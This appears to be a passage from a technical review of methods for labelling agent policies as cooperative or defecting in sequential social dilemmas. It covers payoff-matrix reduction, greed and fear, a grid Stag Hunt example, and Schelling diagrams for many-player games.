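To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues made 11 policies for each agent, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and played them against each other. As expected in a Prisoner's Dilemma, total reward rose as both agents became more cooperative, but each agent earned more by being less cooperative while its partner's policy stayed the same.

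The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, to infer the grade from play. The training examples came only from the two extremes, labelled 1 for full cooperation and 0 for full defection. For Gathering, there were 4,000 examples at each of four lengths, from 40 to 70 steps, split evenly between the extremes. The network outputs the probability that the play came from the cooperative policy. To grade a mixed policy, the researchers averaged this output until it settled.

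The detector's averaged output rose almost linearly with the true weight in both games. Wang and colleagues describe its accuracy as high, but they report it in plots and give no error rate. The relation between output and weight also depended on the observing agent's own policy, so they fitted a separate line for each observing policy. The detector was less accurate when an opponent changed policy quickly, because detecting a change took several episodes.

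This test is easier than the one an analyst would usually face, because every policy in it was a mixture of the two policies that supplied the training examples. It doesn't show how the detector would grade an agent that someone else had trained and that was aggressive in a different way. In Gathering, the network relied mainly on how often the agent fired, which an analyst could have counted directly. In Apple-Pear, cooperators and defectors both take their favourite fruit when they are close to it, so a defector can easily look like a cooperator.

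In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) grades an agent's goal instead of its actions. An agent with degree of cooperation $a$ maximises $V_1 + a V_2$, where $V_1$ is its own expected return and $V_2$ is its partner's. This scale is also uneven, because equal increases in $a$ can change behaviour by different amounts. In the Coin Game, for example, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent receives 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner receives $-2$. Counting only these rewards, taking a coin of the partner's colour changes the agent's objective by $1 - 2a$, so the agent takes it if $a$ is below 0.5 and leaves it if $a$ is above 0.5. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.4 would therefore not change the agent's behaviour, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would make the agent leave its partner's coins.

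Baumann also proposes estimating a partner's degree of cooperation by assigning a probability to each possible value and updating these probabilities after every action. The update requires knowing how likely an agent with each degree of cooperation is to take that action. An observer that misjudges how its partner understands the environment could mistake clumsy cooperation for defection.

### Telling a language model what to be

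When the players are language models, the researcher can assign each role in the prompt. Guo and colleagues did this with five copies of GPT-6-Luna in their versions of Cleanup and Harvest. They told cooperators to care about the whole group and to be willing to give up some of their own apples or points, and they told defectors, "You care only about your own score." The rest of the prompt was the same for both, and no agent was told the others' roles.

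These instructions describe a motive but don't specify how to act. A defector in Cleanup could clean if it judged that cleaning would be worthwhile, whereas Hughes and colleagues' defectors could not clean. The two papers use "defector" for different policies, so their results for defectors are not directly comparable.

Researchers can measure whether a model follows its role. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models harvest a shared stock over up to six rounds. In some groups, four candidates for leader had personas ranging from altruistic, which puts the group's reward first, to competitive, which tries to earn more than the others. The table shows the average harvest per round in groups with one candidate of each type. Its last row shows how much each agent could take from a full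 stock, at the average rate of regrowth, without lowering the stock in the next round.

| Persona | GPT-4o, 8 agents | GPT-4.1, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 4.74 | 0.31 |
| Prosocial | 4.69 | 1.24 |
| Individualistic | 7.28 | 2.26 |
| Competitive | 11.46 | 6.55 |
| Sustainable harvest | 6.25 | 2.50 |

The personas had roughly the intended effect, as the competitive agents took the most in both settings. But the individualists took more than the sustainable amount in the smaller groups and slightly less in the larger ones. A researcher who labelled agents by their harvest would call the same persona defecting in one setting and cooperative in the other. When GPT-4o agents played under a single competitive leader with no elections, that leader took 34.73 per round, three times as much as in the table. Those groups survived for little more than one round, so the average comes almost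 entirely from when the stock was full and there was most to take.

### Judging actions by their effects

An accurate count of an agent's actions can still be a poor measure of cooperation. In Harvest, for instance, firing the beam removed players and gave the apples time to regrow, although it looks hostile. A common measure of cooperation in the Coin Game is the share of the coins an agent collects that are its own colour. An agent that takes every coin it can reach scores about 0.5, and one that leaves all of its partner's coins scores 1.

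The share of an agent's coins that match its own colour ignores how many coins it took in total. Suppose one red agent collects 40 coins, 28 of them red, while another red agent in a separate episode collects 10 coins, five of them red. The first scores 0.7 and the second 0.5, so the first looks more cooperative, even though it took 12 blue coins to the second's five, and its partner lost 24 points rather than 10. The second agent may have taken fewer blue coins just because it is slow, however, and not because it was holding back.

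Baumann mentions an alternative, which is to grade a policy by what the partner can expect to earn, compared with what it would earn against full cooperation or full defection. For a fixed partner policy $\pi_2$, one way to write this is

$$c(\pi) = \frac{V_2^{(\pi,\pi_2)} - V_2^{(\pi^D,\pi_2)}}{V_2^{(\pi^C,\pi_2)} - V_2^{(\pi^D,\pi_2)}}$$

If the partner earns 10 points against the defecting policy, 50 against the cooperative one and 40 against the policy in question, the grade is 0.75, because 40 is three quarters of the way from 10 to 50. Grading by payoff means the analyst doesn't have to guess which actions matter. But the grade depends on the partner, since a partner that defends itself well loses little to a defecting policy. The analyst also needs some other method to label the cooperative and defecting policies used for comparison. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm that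 retaliates against defection, also uses payoffs, but it keeps a running total of what the partner has gained by defecting.

Effects on payoffs can also show whether a count measures cooperation. In a public goods dilemma, contributing should reduce the contributor's payoff and benefit the group. The human Cleanup study tested this with two regressions. For each extra unit of cleaning above the group's average, a person ate 0.97 fewer apples relative to the rest of the group. For each extra unit in a group's average cleaning, its members ate 3.69 more apples on average. Cleaning was therefore a sensible basis for the labels in this game, though these are correlations from ordinary play, and some of the difference between groups may reflect skill.

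### Circular labels

A label taken from an outcome cannot explain that outcome. If a researcher calls a Harvest group cooperative because its apples lasted, the finding that cooperative groups make their apples last says nothing new. The circle is harder to see when a formula stands between the label and the outcome. Faulkner and colleagues define a cooperative policy as one that harvests at the sustainable level. With stock $S$, capacity $M$, regrowth factor $\rho$ and $k$ agents, this level is

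$$\psi = \max\left(\frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho},\, 0\right)$$

If $\psi$ is positive and every agent takes exactly $\psi$, the remaining stock is $M/\rho$, which regrows to $M$. It therefore follows from the definition of cooperation that a group of cooperators keeps the stock full, provided the regrowth factor is the one in the formula. The study's main result avoids this circularity because it compares the survival of groups with and without elected leaders, and that comparison does not depend on how cooperation is defined.

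Labels based on effects have a similar problem. Suppose an analyst calls a policy cooperative because a cooperating partner earns more against it than against the defecting policy. $R > S$ then holds automatically, because it is the same comparison. The analyst still has to check whether the game contains greed or fear.

Labelling policies by the rewards they were trained on can guarantee even more of the result. Suppose the players are interchangeable and training works perfectly. Two agents trained on their summed reward then earn the highest total available, so $2R \ge 2P$ and $2R \ge T + S$. If two selfish agents have reached best responses to each other, neither can gain by switching to the cooperative policy, so $P \ge S$. If the selfish pair also earns less than the cooperative pair, then $R > P$ and therefore $R > S$, and every condition for a social dilemma holds, apart from possible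 ties. The experiment has then established only that selfish learning lowers the group's total reward. Real training is imperfect, so the inequalities can fail, but a researcher who finds that they hold should say how much of the result the labels guaranteed.

The choice of cut-off can also favour a theory. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) tests a predicted boundary between cooperative and uncooperative outcomes for pairs of learning agents that repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. It compares three definitions of a cooperative outcome:

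- Both agents defect less than 50% of the time.
- Both agents cooperate at least 50% of the time.
- Both agents cooperate more than half as often as they would if they followed win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

Suppose a pair of agents spends 45% of its time in mutual cooperation, 30% in mutual defection and the rest with one agent exploiting the other. The pair is cooperative by the first definition but not by the second. If a win-stay, lose-shift pair would cooperate 80% of the time, the threshold under the third definition is 40%, so the original pair is cooperative by that definition too.

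The predicted boundary looked weak under the strict second definition and better under the third. The paper concludes that the second definition matched the agents' behaviour poorly, and that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating rather than where full cooperation begins. This is reasonable, but a forgiving strategy that restores cooperation after a lapse also motivated the boundary. A definition based on such a strategy is more likely to agree with the boundary, so it helps that the paper reports all three definitions.

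### What a paper should report

Readers can check a label only if the paper describes the labelling rule in enough detail for them to reapply it. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), which studies language models that choose between sharing a prize and taking it, gives its rule as an algorithm. The rule computes several rates from the players' moves, such as how often a player changed its choice or copied its opponent's last one. One label, "mostly cooperative", applies only to players that split in at least 70% of rounds.

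Stating the rule also lets readers see its limits. A player whose opponent has just stolen either steals or splits, so the paper's retaliation and forgiveness rates always add up to 1, and each can be calculated from the other. When a player and its opponent both always split, the player copies the opponent's last move every time and so matches tit-for-tat perfectly, although it might never retaliate against a steal. A label therefore needs a description of the partners the player faced, the version of the game, and whether random exploration was switched on.

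A paper that labels policies using a cut-off should state the exact metric, how the researchers chose the cut-off and whether they did so before seeing the payoffs. It should also show the spread of scores across independently trained policies, including how many fell in the middle and received no label. Where the cut-off is a matter of judgement, the researchers should repeat the analysis with other reasonable values and report any conclusion that changes. If the label comes from a training condition, a reward, a restriction or a prompt, the paper should give the full setting or wording and report a separate measurement of what the labelled agents did. Guo and colleagues print both of their role prompts in full, and Faulkner and colleagues report harvests for each persona.

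## How is a two-player game reduced to a payoff matrix?

A researcher who has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones can treat the long game as a single choice. Before the episode starts, each player picks a policy from one of the sets and follows it to the end. The players' choices of set can combine in four ways, and the average rewards for each combination form a two-by-two table, the *empirical payoff matrix*.

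The general method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to studies of simulated markets around 2001. Those markets allowed too many bidding rules to analyse them all, and no formula gave the payoffs, so researchers chose a few rules, simulated traders who used them, and looked for equilibria in the resulting payoff table.

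### Filling the four cells

Leibo and colleagues applied the method to Gathering and Wolfpack as follows:

1. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for player 1, and another of each for player 2.
2. Play an episode with each of the four combinations: both cooperate, both defect, only player 1 cooperates, only player 2 cooperates.
3. Enter both players' rewards in the cell for that combination.
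4. Repeat with new draws until the averages in the cells settle.
5. Test the social dilemma inequalities on the averages.

If the players are interchangeable, the cooperator's reward in an episode against a defector gives one estimate of S, and the defector's reward gives one estimate of T.

Each payoff matrix describes one version of a game. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples reappeared in Gathering and how long players were removed after being hit, and they estimated a separate matrix for each pair of settings.

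The formal definition of the four payoffs uses discounted returns. Averaging total rewards is simpler, but the results can differ when one policy receives its rewards later than another. In Gathering, for example, an aggressive player spends time aiming before it has the apples to itself, so total rewards slightly overstate the value of aggression to an agent that discounts.

### How many episodes are enough?

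Watching the averages settle is a weak check because a running average always flattens out. The thousandth episode can move it by at most a thousandth of the range of possible rewards. Comparing the cells' standard errors with the difference between their payoffs is more useful. If P is 20 and S is 18, each with a standard error of 2, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8, so the data don't establish whether there is any fear (P > S).

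With too few episodes, noise can also create equilibria that the real game lacks. Wellman and colleagues showed this with 100 randomly generated auction games, each with three bidders and three bidding rules. After 100 simulations of each combination of rules, many of the apparent equilibria were spurious. The spurious equilibria steadily disappeared as the number of simulations rose to 1,000.

A standard bound gives a number of episodes that is certain to suffice. Let $c$ be the range of possible rewards and $K$ the number of payoffs to estimate, which is eight for a two-by-two table with two players. To get every payoff within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to play

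$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

episodes per cell. If every payoff is within $\epsilon$, then at any true equilibrium no player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ in the estimated table by switching.

Such bounds are conservative. In a small auction example with 20 simulations per cell, Wellman and colleagues used a related bound to calculate that payoffs could be off by as much as 5.63. They also used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the collected data and rebuilds the payoff table each time. This suggested that a player at the estimated equilibrium could gain about 0.24 on average by switching strategies in the true game, whereas the actual gain was 0.01.

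Running more episodes does not make up for training too few policies. Ten thousand episodes between three cooperators and three defectors would give very precise payoff estimates for those six networks, but six others trained the same way might produce a different matrix. A bootstrap can capture this variation between training runs only if it resamples the runs as well as the episodes.

### What an average can hide

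Averaging payoffs over different policies can produce a kind of game that no pair of players faced. Suppose R = 6 and P = 1 in every draw. Half the draws give T = 9 and S = 2, which is a game of Chicken, and the other half give T = 5 and S = −2, which is a Stag Hunt. The averages give T = 7 and S = 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, avoid this by keeping the matrices separate. They study pairs of sellers whose programs set prices repeatedly and can learn to cooperate by keeping prices high at customers' expense. They trained 1,000 pricing policies with Q-learning, the kind of learning rule Leibo and colleagues used, and sorted them by how much each colluded with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent trained to exploit it.

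Each player in the reduced game chooses a category of policy and a speed at which to continue learning, which gives ten options. Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each option, played every pairing from 100 starting points, and repeated the process 40 times with new draws so that they could report a confidence interval for each option's performance. They redrew if a draw produced the same policy twice, or two policies that had trained together, so that shared behaviour would not inflate the payoff to cooperation. When both sellers had costs of 1, the game had an equilibrium in which profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Collusion largely disappeared when one seller had lower costs, because that seller did better by undercutting.

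The options can also be language models rather than levels of cooperation. In *CoopEval* (2026), each player chooses a model to play for it, and each cell holds the payoffs for one pair of models.

### The greed and fear plot

Plotting two-by-two matrices as points makes them easier to compare. Leibo and colleagues put fear, P − S, on the horizontal axis and greed, T − R, on the vertical axis. Prisoner's Dilemmas are at the top right, where both are positive. Chicken is at the top left, where only greed is positive, and Stag Hunt is at the bottom right, where only fear is. Games at the bottom left give players no motive to defect, because neither is positive. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) sorts games the same way.

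The position of a point doesn't settle whether the game is a dilemma, because the plot leaves out the gap between R and P. Write $g$ for greed and $f$ for fear, so that $T = R + g$ and $S = P - f$. The condition $2R > T + S$ then becomes

$$g - f < R - P$$

A game of Chicken can fail this test if greed is too strong. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), for example, R is 3, P is 1 and fear in Chicken is −1, so greed has to stay below 1, because at 1 both T + S and 2R equal 6. The researcher also has to check that R > P and R > S.

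A point's distance from the axes also matters. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats greed and fear as two measures of how strong a dilemma is, and cites earlier findings that cooperation responds more to changes in fear than to changes in greed. Doubling every reward doubles both greed and fear, so dividing them by R − P makes games with different reward scales comparable. A point close to an axis needs error bars, because a small error could move it into another quadrant.

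Players who aren't interchangeable each need their own point. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. With years counted as negative payoffs, the first prisoner has R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0, and the second has R = −6, P = −7, S = −8 and T = −5. Greed and fear are 1 for both, so they face equally strong dilemmas. Comparing their payoffs directly would be misleading, since the second prisoner gets five years for exploiting the first, while the first gets three years for being exploited.

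The same paper checked an unequal version of the Coin Game. One agent received a reward of 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when its partner took one of its coins, while the other received 0.5 and lost 1. To make agents cooperate, the paper prevented them from taking their partner's coins. It averaged the payoffs over five experiments of ten episodes each. Defecting gave both agents a higher payoff than cooperating, but mutual defection was still a bad outcome. Agents that learned only from their own rewards took coins of either colour and had an average return of about zero.

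### Gathering and Wolfpack

Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Some settings gave no dilemma, either because R did not exceed P or because there was neither greed nor fear. When apples return almost at once, for instance, a single player can't collect them as fast as they reappear, so it gains nothing by removing its rival.

P exceeds S in Gathering because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other. Suppose each spends 300 steps of an episode alone on the map and collects an apple every ten steps during that time. Each then gets 30 apples that a player who never fires would miss.

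Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, although the introduction to the 2017 paper simplifies this by describing both games as Prisoner's Dilemmas. The rules of Wolfpack suggest why its matrices varied more. If the bonus for hunting together is large, a wolf with a cooperative partner loses by going off alone, which removes greed. Fear can also disappear, because a wolf that stays near a selfish partner is often rewarded for being inside the capture radius when that partner makes a kill.

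Gathering and Wolfpack both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, but larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because defection is harder to learn than cooperation in Gathering, while cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack because it requires coordinating with a partner. A payoff matrix does not show how hard each behaviour is to learn, because it is calculated from policies that have already been trained.

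### Policies from a different version of the game

Leibo and colleagues trained the cooperators and defectors in these matrices at opposite extremes of each game's settings, such as plentiful and scarce apples in Gathering. They used the same policies to estimate the matrix at every setting, including settings that neither group had trained on.

This can distort every cell. Where apples are plentiful, a defector trained in scarcity may keep firing when it would do better to eat. T and P are then lower than they would be for a defector trained amid plenty, and greed looks weaker than it is. Where apples are scarce, a cooperator trained on a peaceful map may never have learned to dodge. Leibo and colleagues showed that agents can learn this, because their agents became better at avoiding hits when allowed to store more past experience. Cooperators that could dodge would have a higher S, so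 a matrix based on cooperators that can't exaggerates fear. R may also be too low if the cooperators harvest a sparse map inefficiently, which exaggerates greed.

These errors don't cancel predictably. The matrix still correctly describes what happens when those particular policies meet in that version of the game, but it is a weaker guide to the incentives of agents trained in that version. A researcher can reduce the problem by training each policy further in the game under study before filling the cells, and then checking that the policy's label still fits.

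### A Stag Hunt on a grid

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) applied roughly this reduction to a small game in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid containing a stag and two plants, and both can see the whole grid. If both agents are on the stag's square, each gets 25. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2, and one that reaches the stag alone gets −1. An agent freezes after receiving a reward, and the episode ends once both have received one. Each agent therefore gets a single reward per episode, as in a matrix game.

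Each of the eight variants has a three-letter label. The letters show, in order, whether the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement are fixed (F) or random (R). A stag with "fixed" movement heads for the nearest agent. In RFR, the agents start in random places, and the stag starts in the centre and wanders at random.

Yasir and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners five times in each variant. In five variants, the agents mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three, FFR, RFR and RRR, their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, the total when both forage. The researchers used these foragers as the defecting policies.

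The cooperators trained on a two-stage curriculum. For the first 500 rounds, plants gave no reward and every step carried a penalty of 0.5, which encouraged the agents to catch the stag quickly. For the next 500, they trained under the original rules, so both kinds of policy had trained in the game they would play against each other.

The researchers then played the policies against each other and averaged player 1's payoffs over 5,000 episodes for each cell. Greed, fear and the last column are calculated from these averages. The bottom row shows what perfect hunters and foragers would get.

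| Variant | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFR | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | −13.27 | 1.49 | 10% of the time |
| RFR | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | −8.81 | 1.48 | 14% of the time |
| RRR | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | −6.42 | 1.53 | 19% of the time |
| Perfect play | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −23 | 3 | 12% of the time |

In RFR, each inequality is easy to check:

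- R > P holds, since 10.76 > 1.93.
- R > S holds, since 10.76 > 0.45.
- 2R > T + S holds, since 21.52 > 2.40.
- There is no greed, since T is 8.81 below R, but there is fear, since P is 1.48 above S.

The game is therefore a Stag Hunt, and sampling error can't plausibly change this. With rewards between −1 and 25, the cautious bound given earlier puts all eight payoffs within about 0.62 of their true values with 95% confidence. Fear could therefore be wrong by at most twice that, 1.25, which is less than its estimated value of 1.48.

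The matrix has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, one where both hunt and one where both forage. If both hunt, switching to foraging would lower player 1's payoff from 10.76 to 1.95. If both forage, switching to hunting would lower it from 1.93 to 0.45. Player 2's payoffs are slightly different but lead to the same result. An outcome where only one player hunts is not an equilibrium, because that player gains by switching to foraging. The matrix gives each player only two options, so the two equilibria may not remain equilibria when players can use any policy.

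Each agent gets 25, 2 or −1, so an average of 10.76 means that two hunters caught the stag together in only 38 to 45% of episodes. The rest of the time they foraged or reached the stag alone. Against a forager, a hunter averaged 0.45, so it ended up on a plant about half the time. "Hunting" in this matrix is therefore a policy that tries for the stag but often ends up on a plant instead, which is why S is well above −1.

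### Which equilibrium is the risky one?

Mutual hunting is better for both players, but a player might still forage if it doubts its partner. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner hunts. In RFR, hunting has the higher expected payoff when

$$10.76\,p + 0.45\,(1-p) > 1.95\,p + 1.93\,(1-p)$$

Collecting terms gives $8.81\,p > 1.48\,(1-p)$, so

$$p > \frac{1.48}{1.48 + 8.81} \approx 0.144$$

A player should hunt if it thinks its partner is more than about 14% likely to hunt. For any Stag Hunt, the same calculation gives a threshold of $f/(f-g)$, where $f$ is fear and $g$ is greed.

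An equilibrium of a symmetric two-by-two game is *risk-dominant* if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting in RFR earns about 5.6 on average and foraging about 1.9. Hunting is therefore risk-dominant as well as better for both players, and the same is true in FFR and RRR.

Yasir and colleagues instead call mutual foraging "risk-dominant", because foraging minimises the danger from an uncooperative partner. But this means that foraging has the best worst case, which is different from risk dominance. A forager in RFR can expect at least 1.93 whichever policy its partner uses, while a hunter can expect at least 0.45. A very cautious player might prefer the forager's guarantee, but a player that maximises its expected reward would need to be at least 86% sure that its partner will forage before choosing to forage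 itself.

The independent learners nevertheless settled on foraging in all three variants. The matrix correctly showed that mutual foraging was an equilibrium, but it gave no reason to expect that outcome over mutual hunting, and the usual criterion for choosing between equilibria favoured hunting. The agents still foraged when Yasir and colleagues ran up to 12,000 rounds instead of 1,000, with many learning settings.

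A more likely explanation than discounting is that the matrix describes a choice between two trained policies, which an agent early in training doesn't have. While its partner is still moving more or less at random, an agent that reaches the stag will usually be alone and lose a point, but a plant gives 2 points whatever the partner does. Discounting is an unlikely explanation because the agents discounted by 1% per step. A stag caught after 50 steps was still worth about 15 to them, and its value would take about 250 steps to fall to that of a plant.

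Agents failed to learn to hunt the stag in three variants of the game. Yasir and colleagues attribute this to the stag's unpredictability, which all three variants shared, but agents in a fourth variant did learn to hunt a randomly moving stag. They also trained a single controller that moved both agents and learned from their combined reward. This controller had no partner to distrust, but it did about as badly in the same three variants.

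## How is the reduction done with more than two players?

A payoff table for two players and two kinds of policy has four cells, and each extra player doubles that number. A table for five players has 32 cells with five payoffs in each, or 160 payoffs. The twelve-player commons game needs 4,096 cells and 49,152 payoffs. Hughes and colleagues call the table "unwieldy" for more than two players, because each extra player adds a dimension.

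Most of these numbers are redundant if the players are interchangeable and all policies with the same label behave alike. A player's payoff then depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. With five players, zero to four others can cooperate, which leaves five payoffs for a cooperator and five for a defector. With twelve players, 24 payoffs remain in total.

A *Schelling diagram* plots these payoffs as two curves. The economist Thomas Schelling used such plots in 1973 to study either-or choices whose payoff depends on what everyone else chooses, such as whether to wear a helmet in ice hockey. Perolat and colleagues estimated Schelling diagrams for trained agents in the commons game, and Hughes and colleagues then used the diagrams to define sequential social dilemmas with many players.

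### How to read the diagram

Let $R_c(k)$ be the average return of the cooperators in a group with $k$ cooperators, and $R_d(k)$ the average return of the defectors in such a group. Suppose that $x$ of a player's companions cooperate. If the player cooperates too, the group has $x+1$ cooperators, and if it defects, the group has $x$. For a group of $N$ players, the diagram therefore plots

$$C(x) = R_c(x+1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(x) = R_d(x) \qquad \text{for } x = 0, 1, \ldots, N-1$$

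The gap $D(x) - C(x)$ is what a player gains by defecting while the others keep to their choices. The slope of each curve is the effect of one more of the other players cooperating. These two quantities can be varied separately in a three-player game from *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models. Each player starts with 2 points and can give up $c$ points to give $b$ points to each of the others, so $C(x) = 2 - c + bx$ and $D(x) = 2 + bx$. Raising $b$ makes both lines steeper, so the others' cooperation is more valuable, but the gain from defecting stays at $c$.

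With two players, the left end of the diagram ($x=0$) holds S and P, and the right end ($x=1$) holds R and T. The defector's curve is higher at the left end if there is fear, and higher at the right end if there is greed.

A group with $k$ cooperators is at an equilibrium of the reduced game if no cooperator gains by defecting and no defector gains by cooperating:

$$C(k-1) \ge D(k-1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(k) \ge C(k)$$

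If nobody cooperates, only the second condition applies, and if everybody does, only the first.

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with six players who pair up to row boats across a river to reach apples. A rower can paddle, which is fast but penalised if the partner doesn't paddle too, or flail, which is slow but safe. The researchers trained paddlers and flailers by adding 5 points for the intended stroke and subtracting 5 for the other. With three paddlers among the other five players, a paddler earned about 800 on average and a flailer about 490, so the sixth player should paddle. When paddlers were rare, flailing earned more, so the two payoff curves cross. The game is therefore a six-player Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium where everyone flails and another where everyone paddles.

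To estimate the curves, a researcher runs episodes with every possible number of cooperators, from zero to $N$. Groups with three cooperators supply the cooperator's payoff at $x=2$ and the defector's payoff at $x=3$. The two points above any value of $x$ come from different episodes, so the uncertainty of the gap between them combines the errors of both. The shaded bands in the boat race diagram are quartiles, which show how much individual payoffs varied, not how precisely the averages are known.

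### A five-player example

Suppose five interchangeable players face these payoffs:

| Other cooperators | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

If nobody else cooperates, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Once somebody else cooperates, defecting gives the higher payoff. Any equilibrium without randomising therefore has exactly one cooperator. That player's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it defected, and each of the other four would fall from 5 to 4 by cooperating. With two cooperators, either could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting, and the gain from defecting is larger when more players cooperate.

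The same payoffs, rearranged by group, give the totals:

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 45 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

The total payoff rises from 22 at the equilibrium to 50 when everyone cooperates. The four players who defect at the equilibrium would all prefer full cooperation, which gives them 10 each instead of 5, but none of them can bring it about alone.

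The diagram doesn't show which player will cooperate, and each of the five would prefer that someone else did. If they can't settle this in advance, there is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with a probability of about 20%. In that equilibrium, nobody cooperates in about a third of episodes, and the expected total is about 18, which is worse than with one reliable cooperator.

The volunteer's dilemma, another game in *Coopshift*, has the same pattern of incentives. Everyone receives a benefit if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer bears the full cost. A second volunteer adds no further benefit, whereas in the five-player example every additional cooperator raises the total.

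### The many-player definition

Hughes and colleagues keep the two separate sets of policies from the two-player definition but replace the inequalities with three conditions for $N$ players. As printed, these are:

1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
3. There is fear, meaning $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for sufficiently small $i$, or greed, meaning $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for sufficiently large $i$, or both.

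The second condition refers to $R_c(0)$, the average return of cooperators in a group with no cooperators. The third compares the average returns of cooperators and defectors in the same group. This shows which of them earn more, but a player deciding whether to cooperate needs to compare its return in two different groups, one where it cooperates and one where it defects.

In the five-player example, the lone cooperator gets 2 and each defector gets 5. There is no fear here, because a lone cooperator who defected would get 0, not 5, but the third condition, read literally, implies that there is.

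The printed condition can classify a game as a dilemma even when no player has any reason to defect. In a two-player game with R = 5, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The game still meets the condition because, when one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives formulas from which the size of the discrepancy follows. In its donation game, every player meets every other, and a cooperator pays $c$ to give its partner $b$. Averaged over these meetings, a cooperator trails a defector in the same group by

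$$c + \frac{b}{N-1}$$

A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses only $c$. The extra term arises because a defector receives help from every cooperator in the group, while a cooperator receives help only from the other cooperators. The term is negligible in a population of thousands, but with five players, $c=1$ and $b=4$, it doubles the apparent loss from cooperating.

Hughes and colleagues clearly had the right comparison in mind, since they define the diagram by the curves $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the number of other cooperators. Nor can a different reading of the index rescue all three conditions. If it counts the cooperators in the whole group, $R_c(0)$ has no meaning. If it counts only the others, $R_c(N)$ has none, because a player has just $N-1$ companions. Conditions that match the diagram are:

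1. $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
2. $R_c(N) > R_c(1)$, where $R_c(1)$ is the payoff of a lone cooperator.
3. $R_d(x) > R_c(x+1)$ for small $x$, starting at 0 (fear), or for large $x$, up to $N-1$ (greed), or both.

Other papers repeat this slip. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) copy the definition in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* and, for four-player games, write greed as $R_d(3) > R_c(3)$ and fear as $R_d(0) > R_c(0)$. Guo and colleagues also reprint the conditions, but compare $R_c(x+1)$ with $R_d(x)$ when they analyse their own diagrams.

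The many-player definition also has no counterpart to $2R > T + S$, so a game can qualify even if the group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. A researcher who wants full cooperation to be the best outcome for the group must also check the total payoffs. For three players, *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025) requires, among other conditions, that a player benefit when the others cooperate, whatever the player does itself. Both curves in a Schelling diagram must then rise from left to right. Hughes and colleagues don't require this either.

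### Tagging in the commons

Perolat and colleagues used the diagram to follow how incentives changed during training. They divided the policies in their twelve-player commons game into taggers, which used the beam, and non-taggers. The horizontal axis showed the number of non-taggers.

After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers, however many non-taggers there were. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium had all twelve players tagging. The group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so the equilibrium was inefficient.

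The peak at seven non-taggers makes it doubtful that non-taggers should be called cooperators. If each additional non-tagger helped the group, the average would be highest with twelve. An intermediate peak fits the earlier finding that the beam protects the apples by keeping some harvesters out of the game. The peak also doesn't settle whether the first condition of the many-player definition holds, because a group that does best with seven non-taggers might do better or worse with twelve than with none.

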